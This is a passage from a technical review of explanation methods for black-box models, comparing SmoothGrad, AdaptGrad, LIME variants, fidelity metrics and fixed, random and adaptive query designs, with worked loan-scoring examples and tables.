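The bump still only approximates a real change in the atmosphere. Sulphur dioxide absorbs at both 3.65 and 4.04 micrometres, so more of the gas would normally raise both bands, but a bump at 4.04 leaves the 3.65 band unchanged. Clarke and colleagues accept this because they want to attribute importance to regions of the spectrum rather than to whole gases. In the carbon dioxide test, the best-fitting atmosphere reproduced only about half of the bump's height.

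Scaling the bump by the noise in its central bin can also push neighbouring bins too far. At one edge of the HAT-P-26 b spectrum, the first bin is 54.5 per cent noisier than the next. A bump centred on the first bin, with a height of three times that bin's noise, moves the next bin by 3.7 times its noise, which is outside the intended range. Scaling each bin by its own noise would prevent this, but the bump would no longer be smooth.

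The neural network had a different problem. Its dropout stayed on, so its outputs were random. A single pass varied by about 0.7 in the base-10 logarithm of sulphur dioxide, more than the whole response to a perturbation of three noise units either way. Averaging 1,000 passes reduced this to about 0.02, which was enough for measuring the overall importance of each bin, but not the slopes between steps only 0.06 noise units apart. Clarke and colleagues solved this by drawing 1,000 dropout patterns once and reusing them for every spectrum, so that the randomness cancelled when they subtracted one output from another. This is a useful way around noise in finite differences, but it requires control over the model's randomness.

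### SmoothGrad and its hand-set noise

Image classifiers have far more inputs than a spectrum has bins, and methods for explaining them often use gradients from inside the network. These gradients produce maps that colour each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the class score, but many of the highlighted pixels look random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce this noise in *SmoothGrad*.

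They suspected that the gradient changes sharply over distances too small to matter. In one example, they moved an image along a short line towards a copy with very faint noise. The image looked the same and the network classified it correctly throughout, yet the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably. Unlike the output noise in a two-point slope, these changes are part of the function itself, so repeating the same query would not average them out.

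SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

(1/n) · Σ ∇f(x0 + ε_j), with each ε_j drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the step size. Smilkov and his co-authors chose it by eye, and found that 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values gave clear maps that kept the structure of the image. They saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They found that the best noise level depends on the image, but offered no rule for setting it.

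Smilkov and colleagues' evidence is also visual. They inspected 200 images and found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. This does not establish that the maps are more faithful. They acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide their importance. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that averaging makes the explanation slightly less local than the plain gradient.

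Noise can also push a pixel outside its valid range, below black or above white. If σ is 15 per cent of the range, a pixel with a brightness of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 ends up below zero in 37 per cent of the copies. Clipping these values to zero would raise the pixel's average brightness from 0.05 to 0.088, so the copies would no longer be centred on the original image.

### AdaptGrad's rule

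In *AdaptGrad*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that these out-of-range values add their own noise to the explanation. If an image's brightness values were spread evenly over the range, about 8 per cent of SmoothGrad's sampled values would fall outside it at a noise level of 10 per cent, and about 16 per cent at a level of 20 per cent. An earlier version of their paper, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024), uses a confidence level to choose σ, and AdaptGrad's rule also includes one.

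AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own noise level, based on its distance from the nearer end of the range:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2)).

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value, x_min and x_max are the ends of the range, c is a confidence level that the user chooses, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities for the normal distribution. With c = 0.95, the divisor is 2.24, so the nearer end of the range lies 2.24 standard deviations from xᵢ. At most 2.5 per cent of the values then fall outside the range, which is stricter than the 5 per cent that a confidence level of 0.95 might suggest.

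We can compare the two methods on a dark pixel and a mid-grey one. To see why the range matters, suppose the network's gradient for each pixel is 1 inside the range and 5 outside it, where the training images never constrained the gradient.

| Pixel value | Method | Noise level σ | Out of range | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | SmoothGrad, 15 per cent | 0.150 | 37% | 2.48 |
| 0.05 | AdaptGrad | 0.022 | 1.25% | 1.05 |
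| 0.50 | SmoothGrad, 15 per cent | 0.150 | 0.09% | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | AdaptGrad | 0.223 | 2.5% | 1.10 |

For the dark pixel, SmoothGrad's average is two and a half times the gradient inside the range, and AdaptGrad removes nearly all of this error. For the grey pixel, AdaptGrad uses more noise than SmoothGrad and does slightly worse. With brightness spread evenly, AdaptGrad's root-mean-square noise level is 13 per cent, well within the noise levels that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. It moves the image about as far in total as SmoothGrad does, but moves pixels near the ends of the brightness range less and those in the middle more.

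The formula gives completely black or white pixels a noise level of zero. The black background of a handwritten digit, for example, stays black in every copy. Its gradients can still vary between copies because of noise in the grey pixels, but an image that is almost entirely black and white gets very little smoothing.

Zhou and colleagues report that AdaptGrad removed almost all the noise in plain gradients and outperformed the comparison methods in both visual and numerical tests. This is good evidence that the maps are cleaner, but weaker evidence that they are more faithful, for the same reason as with SmoothGrad. Attributing an improvement to the range rule in particular would also require comparing AdaptGrad and SmoothGrad at the same average noise level, because AdaptGrad smooths mid-grey pixels more heavily.

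An image can also be unrealistic even when its pixel values stay in range. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but both methods add independent noise to each pixel, which covers the image in speckles. This repeats the mistake of changing one wavelength alone, but across the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues, again judging by eye, found that the maps were clearest when they combined SmoothGrad with a network trained on noisy images, possibly because speckled images are normal inputs for such a network.

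### The same explanation from queries

SmoothGrad needs gradients from inside the network, but queries alone can give the same answer. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compare it with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. For tables, C-LIME is essentially the same as S-LIME, with normal noise around the instance and none of LIME's bins, distance weights or penalty. They prove that if both methods use the same normal distribution, their expected explanations are identical:

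E[∇f(a)] = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where a is a random perturbation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The right-hand side is the usual formula for the coefficients of a least-squares fit. With one input, it is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input.

The proof uses the fact that the derivative of the normal density at a is the density multiplied by −(a − x0)/σ². Integration by parts can therefore turn an average of the slopes of f into an average of f(a)·(a − x0)/σ², which can be computed from the outputs of f alone. For our applicant and noise with a standard deviation of $1,000, both methods give S-LIME's slope of 0.152.

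Agarwal and colleagues state the result for any function, but integration by parts fails if the output jumps. The bank's decision tree is a counterexample. It is flat between splits, so SmoothGrad returns zero at any noise level, whereas S-LIME gave a slope of 0.47 at a width of $5,000. For trees and forests, the two methods are not interchangeable, and S-LIME, which uses queries, is more informative.

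The theorem also concerns averages over infinitely many draws. In tests with small neural networks on three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features, the two explanations became practically the same after about 100 perturbations. Agreement is much harder to reach for an image, which has far more features. The bound on the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but for C-LIME it also grows in proportion to the number of features. Without a penalty, a linear fit needs at least as many queries as it has coefficients, so matching SmoothGrad's 50 gradients for a photograph could take hundreds of thousands of queries.

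### How the noise level affects convergence

Theory and experiment seem to disagree about whether narrower noise requires more draws. The bound for C-LIME grows without limit as the variance approaches zero or becomes very large. If the user wants high accuracy, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.01 would raise the bound at least ten-thousandfold. But on data on Polish company bankruptcies, Agarwal and colleagues found that both methods converged faster as they reduced the variance from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01. They suspect that their bound is too pessimistic because it covers the worst case.

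The loan example suggests when each pattern applies. The table gives the typical error of the slope after 100 draws, measured from the value each method converges to. The last column shows this error when the black box's outputs include random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Width of the noise in income | Expected slope | SmoothGrad error | C-LIME error, exact outputs | C-LIME error, noisy outputs |
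|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.152 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| $200 | 0.142 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Narrower noise helps when the outputs are exact, because the curve is nearly straight over a short range and every draw gives almost the same answer. If the outputs are noisy, the error at $200 is almost as large as the slope. The experiments used the favourable case of smooth, deterministic networks. The bound assumes only that the outputs lie between −1 and 1, so it must also hold for black boxes whose outputs jump close to the instance. For those, a narrower distribution does require more draws.

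Fast convergence also doesn't show that the perturbed inputs are realistic. Agarwal and colleagues standardised the features and used a variance of 1 in their main tests, so a typical perturbation moves each feature by about one standard deviation, independently of the others. In a company's accounts, such a perturbation can raise profits while cutting sales.

Their theorem offers a way to avoid this because it holds for any invertible covariance matrix. A user could draw noise with the same correlations as the real data, or with AdaptGrad's separate noise level for each pixel, and still use queries to recover the gradient averaged over that noise. Pixels at their minimum or maximum value would be an exception, since AdaptGrad never changes them and the queries can't reveal their effect.

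However, correlated noise makes it harder to estimate each input's slope separately. If annual income and monthly pay move together with a correlation of 0.99 and the outputs are noisy, estimating their slopes takes about 50 times as many queries as with independent noise. If they always move together, no number of queries can separate their slopes, so the three models at the start of this section become indistinguishable. Clarke and colleagues accept a similar loss of detail when they use a bump 0.1 micrometres wide. For the bank, it may be most honest to report a single slope for income, without dividing it between the two entries.

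## How fixed, random and adaptive designs compare when fidelity is measured the same way

Fidelity scores depend on the test points, and papers choose them differently. If one method scores 0.9 in its own paper and another scores 0.5 in a different paper, the test points may account for much of the difference.

### Two lines that swap places

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between the black box's output f(z) and the surrogate's output g(z) over the test points z. It has the same units as the output. R² divides the squared error by the spread of the outputs:

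R² = 1 − Σ(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ(f(z) − m)²,

where m is the mean output over the test points. A surrogate that always returns m scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a third measure, infidelity, which compares output changes instead of outputs. For a list of feature weights Φ and a random perturbation that subtracts I from the instance, it is

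E[(I·Φ − (f(x0) − f(x0 − I)))²].

A surrogate line at the wrong height can therefore still have low infidelity if its slope is right.

We compare the three measures on the smooth loan model and the applicant on $30,000. We fit a narrow line by least squares to incomes within $2,000 of the applicant's and a wide line to incomes within $10,000. The narrow line has a slope of 0.149 and the wide line has a slope of 0.366. The table shows the results of testing both lines on incomes spread evenly within three different distances of the applicant's.

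| Test radius | RMSE, narrow | RMSE, wide | R², narrow | R², wide | Infidelity, narrow | Infidelity, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.96 | −59 | 0.000006 | 0.00016 |
| $5,000 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.65 | −3.0 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| $10,000 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.0141 | 0.0102 |

The narrow line has higher fidelity than the wide line at radii of $2,000 and $5,000, but lower fidelity at $10,000. The ranking reverses at a radius between about $7,000 and $7,500, depending on the fidelity measure. A paper that reported results at only one radius could therefore recommend either line, depending on the radius.

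R² is especially hard to compare between test regions because it measures error relative to how much the score varies within each region. From the narrowest test region to the widest, the wide line's RMSE hardly changes, but its R² rises from −59 to 0.67 because the score's standard deviation rises from 0.009 to 0.13.

Infidelity also depends heavily on the edge of the region. With one input, the slope that minimizes infidelity is an average of two-point slopes, each weighted by the square of its step. If the steps are spread evenly up to some limit, the longest fifth account for about half the weight.

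The best explanation under this measure depends on the perturbations, as it does under the general definition by Han and colleagues. Yeh and colleagues prove that this explanation approaches the gradient if the perturbation I is a tiny change to one feature at a time. If I switches features on and off with particular probabilities, the best explanation consists of the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

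### Why methods win on their own test points

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this dependence in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. If a metric averages the error of a linear explanation over some synthetic neighbourhood, one can define a method that chooses, for each instance, the weights that minimise that average. No other linear explanation can score better than this method's on that metric. With squared error and normal noise, the method is a form of LIME.

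The wide and narrow lines are examples, since each is the best possible line on its own region. The objection also applies to Khadka and colleagues' comparison, which tested ABLE close to the instance and LIME over a much wider range.

Metrics that perturb features can also have a step-size problem. PGI, for example, adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures the average output change. Rawal and colleagues consider a black box that returns 1 if x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, at the instance (2, 2). An explanation that ranks x1 first is correct, but its PGI score rises above zero only if the noise pushes x1 to 0 or below. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about three perturbations in 100,000 do so. With a standard deviation of 2, 16 per cent do, but many of them no longer resemble the data.

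Their alternative, AXE, makes no new queries. It takes an explanation's top-ranked features, finds the records nearest to the instance on those features alone, and checks whether the black box's outputs for those records predict its output for the instance. They tested it on ten models that base decisions on a protected feature, such as race, but are designed to hide this from LIME or SHAP by behaving differently on synthetic inputs. AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature above misleading ones in all ten cases. PGI did so in seven cases, and PGU, which perturbs the lowest-ranked features instead, did so in three.

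This is good evidence against judging explanations only on synthetic inputs. But AXE can't distinguish features that always move together, such as annual income and monthly pay on the bank's form. It also scores only which features rank highest, so it can't show whether a slope is accurate or a step is too long. The general objection applies to AXE too, because a method that chose features to maximise AXE would score highest on it.

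### Six samplers and one set of test records

A fairer comparison uses the same black box, instances and test points for every method. Burger did this with a random forest trained on six features of the Adult census data: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. He explained 250 predictions with six sampling methods. Each time, he drew 1,500 perturbations, fitted a linear surrogate with LIME's weights and ridge penalty, and tested it on the 50 nearest records held out from training.

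Five of the methods drew on the 150 training records nearest to the instance. Burger used these records whole, drew whole records a second time, or shuffled some of their columns to break the links between features. The sixth method was LIME's sampler with binning turned off, which draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. The table's last column shows how often the top-ranked feature differed from the one found with the first draw of whole records.

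| Sampler | Mean squared gap, test records | Absolute gap at the instance | Top feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – |
| Whole records, second draw | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 18% |
| All features shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90% |

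Fidelity hardly differed among the first five samplers, but the explanations often did. Shuffling all the features changed the coefficients about three times as much as a second draw did. A user could therefore get different main reasons for the same prediction from two surrogates that approximate the forest equally well.

Burger suggests that linear surrogates can capture different aspects of a non-linear model. Overlap between features probably contributes too. Marital status and family relationship are usually consistent in real records, so they pose much the same problem as annual income and monthly pay.

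LIME's larger error is harder to interpret. The other samplers again had an advantage, because the test records resembled the nearby training records that those samplers drew on. This advantage is reasonable if the aim is to explain the forest's behaviour near real people. But LIME's sampler differed from the others in both its range and its treatment of links between features, and Burger does not attribute the result to either. The comparison also can't show whether adapting to outputs would have helped, because all six samplers are random designs.

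Burger's Target-Model Skill handles the scale problem by comparing the surrogate with a reference predictor. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to the reference's. In his two-dimensional experiment, where the reference was a constant, the surrogates scored 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 close to the instance. The constant was probably harder to beat near the instance because the outputs varied less there.

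### When theory allows adaptive designs to gain

Adaptive designs barely help in the worst case for linear problems over a convex and symmetric class. Novak (2014), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, attributes this result for integrals to Smolyak and Bakhvalov. For such classes, fixing the query points in advance and taking a weighted sum of the outputs is enough.

If an adaptive method receives an output of zero every time, it queries a particular list of points. Let h be the function in the class that is zero at all those points and has the largest integral. By symmetry, −h is also in the class. The method receives only zeros for both functions and must give the same answer, so its error on at least one of them is at least the integral of h.

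A fixed design can query the same points from the start. If two functions in the class agree at all of these points, half their difference is also in the class and is zero at the points, so its integral is no larger than that of h. If the fixed design takes the midpoint of the range of integrals consistent with the outputs, its error therefore never exceeds the adaptive method's worst-case error. The same argument applies to a slope or a least-squares coefficient.

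Adaptive designs can do better when more is known about the black box. Krieg and Ullrich consider curves that never fall and can rise steeply, by up to √t over a distance t. An adaptive design can approximate such a curve everywhere by using bisection to find where the output crosses evenly spaced levels. To make the guaranteed error ten times smaller, a fixed design needs about 100 times as many queries, while the adaptive one needs roughly 15 times as many. The smooth loan model would not benefit from this method, because its steepness is limited and the error of a fixed grid already falls in proportion to 1/n.

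These results assume exact outputs. Castro, Willett and Nowak study outputs with independent normal noise in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*. They prove that, for functions about equally smooth everywhere, no adaptive design can make the worst-case error fall at a faster rate than fixed or random designs do.

Functions that are constant except for jumps along a boundary are different because they are hard to estimate only near that boundary. The method of Castro and colleagues uses half its queries to sample the whole region evenly and find roughly where the boundary lies, then uses the other half in the cells that seem to contain it. The proof requires at least two inputs, outputs within known limits, and a boundary that is neither fractal nor sharply cusped. The table shows how many times more queries it takes to halve the average squared error, based on their rates without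 the logarithmic factors.

| Inputs | Fixed or random | Two-step adaptive | Limit for any adaptive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 18 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,050,000 | 543,000 | 524,000 |

Adapting helps substantially with two inputs. With twenty, it still saves about half the queries, but far too many remain to be practical. These rates allow for very irregular boundaries and measure error over the whole region, so explaining a simple decision tree locally should be much easier. Still, they suggest that adaptive placement alone can't make the query count practical when there are many inputs, and that a method also has to assume something simpler about the black box.

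Castro and colleagues also warn that if the preview misses part of the boundary, the error carries through to the final estimate. They therefore run the preview on several shifted grids, because a boundary that cuts off only a corner of a cell on one grid may be easier to detect on another.

Adaptive designs have less to gain when the surrogate is linear. Sabato and Munos (2014), in *Active Regression by Stratification*, fit a linear model to data that need not be linear, as LIME does. In general, choosing queries adaptively can't improve the rate at which the error falls, but it can often reduce the error by a constant factor. Their method divides the input space into parts and samples some more heavily than others.

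The loan model shows where such a saving comes from. Suppose we have 100 queries to estimate the average score within $10,000 of the applicant's income. With plain random draws, the typical error is 0.013. The score varies about thirty times as much above $30,000 as below it, so we could make 97 random draws above $30,000 and three below. This reduces the typical error to 0.007, not counting the queries needed to measure the variation in each half. But 100 evenly spaced queries give an error of 0.00001, so this saving is useful mainly when there are too many inputs for a grid.

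A faster theoretical rate may also make no visible difference with a realistic number of samples. *Optimal Sampling Density for Nonparametric Regression* (2021) discusses an adaptive method by Bull that has a faster theoretical rate on suitable subsets of the smooth functions. In the paper's experiment, this advantage did not appear at moderate sample sizes.

### Evidence from surrogate modelling

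Scientists and engineers face the same placement problem when each query is an experiment or a slow simulation. Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, compared fixed, random and adaptive designs on saturation curves, which rise from zero to a plateau, as when a surface gradually fills with gas. They simulated five kinds of curve with noise of about a tenth of the plateau's height and allowed 20 measurements. They varied where each curve rose so that a grid could not be tailored to it.

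Their adaptive design always measured next where a monotone surrogate was most uncertain. Relative to its error, the other designs had these errors:

| Design | Error relative to adaptive |
|---|---|
| Random, spread uniformly | 1.79 |
| Random, denser at small inputs | 1.19 |
| Fixed grid, denser at small inputs | 1.13 |
| Adaptive | 1.00 |

Most of the gain over uniform random draws came from knowing that these curves change fastest at small inputs. Random draws that used this knowledge cut the error by a third. Adapting the step size reduced it by a further 12 per cent compared with the best grid, but only on three of the five kinds of curve. Navabi and Takoudis say they have no explanation for this last gain.

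The adaptive design was more reliable, though. It brought the error below the noise in every run, while the random designs did so in 68 to 94 per cent of runs on the two most sharply structured curves. It also lets the user stop at any point, whereas adding points to an evenly spaced grid means starting again.

The benefit also depended on the surrogate. None of the other surrogates did better with its own adaptive design than on the grid. The uncertainty of the ordinary Gaussian processes was nearly the same everywhere, so their adaptive designs repeatedly sampled the same few inputs.

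The loan score also rises with income and levels off, so the result should carry over fairly well to a plot of the score against income for one applicant. The result is weaker evidence for an explanation with twenty inputs, where nobody knows the shape of the score in advance. The test also measured error over the whole curve rather than near one point.

A plausible adaptive rule can also fail to improve accuracy. In *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates*, Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the factor of safety of an earth slope, which is below 1 if the slope is unstable. They started with 300 simulations chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range of each input. They then added 300 more, either by the same method or by using a preliminary model to choose inputs predicted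 to even out the factors of safety.

Balancing the outputs improved accuracy for slopes with factors between 0.5 and 1 but reduced it for those between 1 and 2. There was no demonstrated gain over the whole range from 0.5 to 2, where engineers make decisions. Teodoru and colleagues also chose points from 22,000 slopes they had already simulated, which let them match the intended balance exactly. They still found no demonstrated gain, so the preliminary model's mistakes do not explain the result. Latin hypercube sampling had already put more than a third of its points between 1 and 2, and balancing removed some of them.

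This is a useful warning for explanation methods that move their queries from the applicant to the decision boundary. The effect sizes don't apply to those methods, because the study used tree ensembles to model a whole range of slopes.

Teodoru and colleagues also criticise an earlier slope study for comparing a model trained on 5,410 adaptively chosen simulations with one trained on only the initial 300, which mainly shows that more data help. They cite Su and colleagues, who found that adaptive designs had no systematic advantage over evenly spread ones across 16 problems. Explanation papers can also end up comparing methods that used different amounts of data if they don't count pilot queries or the queries used to search for a kernel width.

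The most favourable results for steepness-driven designs come from black boxes whose output changes suddenly. Yang, Ming and Guillas (2025), in *Sequential Design for Simulators with Sharp Variations via Deep Gaussian Process Gradients*, use a surrogate whose smoothness can vary from place to place. Their method, GradEnt, estimates where the output is steeper than a threshold and queries where it is most uncertain whether the slope exceeds that threshold. In their two-input test function, about 95 per cent of the output change happens in a strip that covers 5 per cent of the input space, so an even spread of 100 queries would put about five in the strip.

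Yang and colleagues note that very large gradients can concentrate all the queries in a small part of the transition and leave the rest unexplored. They therefore score each candidate by how uncertain the steepness and the output are there. They discard any candidate that another beats on both scores, and pick at random from the remaining candidates.

GradEnt had lower errors than the other methods, both overall and near the transitions, on test functions with two, five and eight inputs and on a model of heat flow in a fluid. But the other methods were all adaptive too, so the experiments do not show how much GradEnt would improve on a grid or random draws. With eight inputs, the same rule did no better than other adaptive rules when Yang and colleagues combined it with an ordinary Gaussian process, because a design cannot make up for a surrogate that is unable to represent the transition.

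Over-concentration is also a risk in local explanation, because a method that keeps querying one steep stretch of the boundary may miss a closer stretch in another direction. The accuracy gains are less relevant here, since a linear surrogate can't follow a sharp transition no matter how many queries lie on it.

### The designs side by side

The query counts in this table come from published settings or from the loan examples, so they are only a rough guide.

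| Design | Queries for one explanation | What it adapts to | Where it gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point slope or FME (fixed) | 2 for one input | Nothing | One meaningful change, exact outputs | Noise hides short steps; long steps hide bends |
| Even grid (fixed) | 10 for one input, 100 for two | Nothing | Smooth black boxes with one or two inputs | Cost explodes with more inputs; narrow changes fall between points |
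| LIME (random) | 5,000 by default | Nothing | Many inputs; all queries can run at once | Describes mostly distant inputs; penalty shrinks slopes when the kernel is narrow |
| S-LIME (random, nearby) | 5,000 in the loan example | Nothing | Slopes of smooth black boxes | Noise at short distances; flat parts of trees |
| Search for h | About 5 for one input | Noise and curvature | Smooth black boxes with noisy outputs | Jumps; a starting step that is too long |
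| RbX | Several thousand for 23 features | Where the output leaves a permitted range | Known cut-offs; inputs that matter together | Noisy outputs; users may read its distances as advice |
| Growing Spheres | Up to 10,000 per layer | The class of each output | Finding what would change a decision | Many inputs; a surrogate fitted there describes the boundary, not the instance |
| Adaptive neighbourhood sampling | 20 in a one-input sketch | Kinks between linear pieces | ReLU networks with large pieces | Black boxes without linear pieces |
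| Focused sampling and EAGLE | About 300 to 500 | Mainly the positions of earlier queries | Repeatable coefficients from few queries | Narrow intervals around a badly fitting line |
| Path placement by output growth | 50 outputs and 50 gradients | Output change between first-pass points | A short climb on a long, flat path | Effects that cancel; changes the first pass misses |
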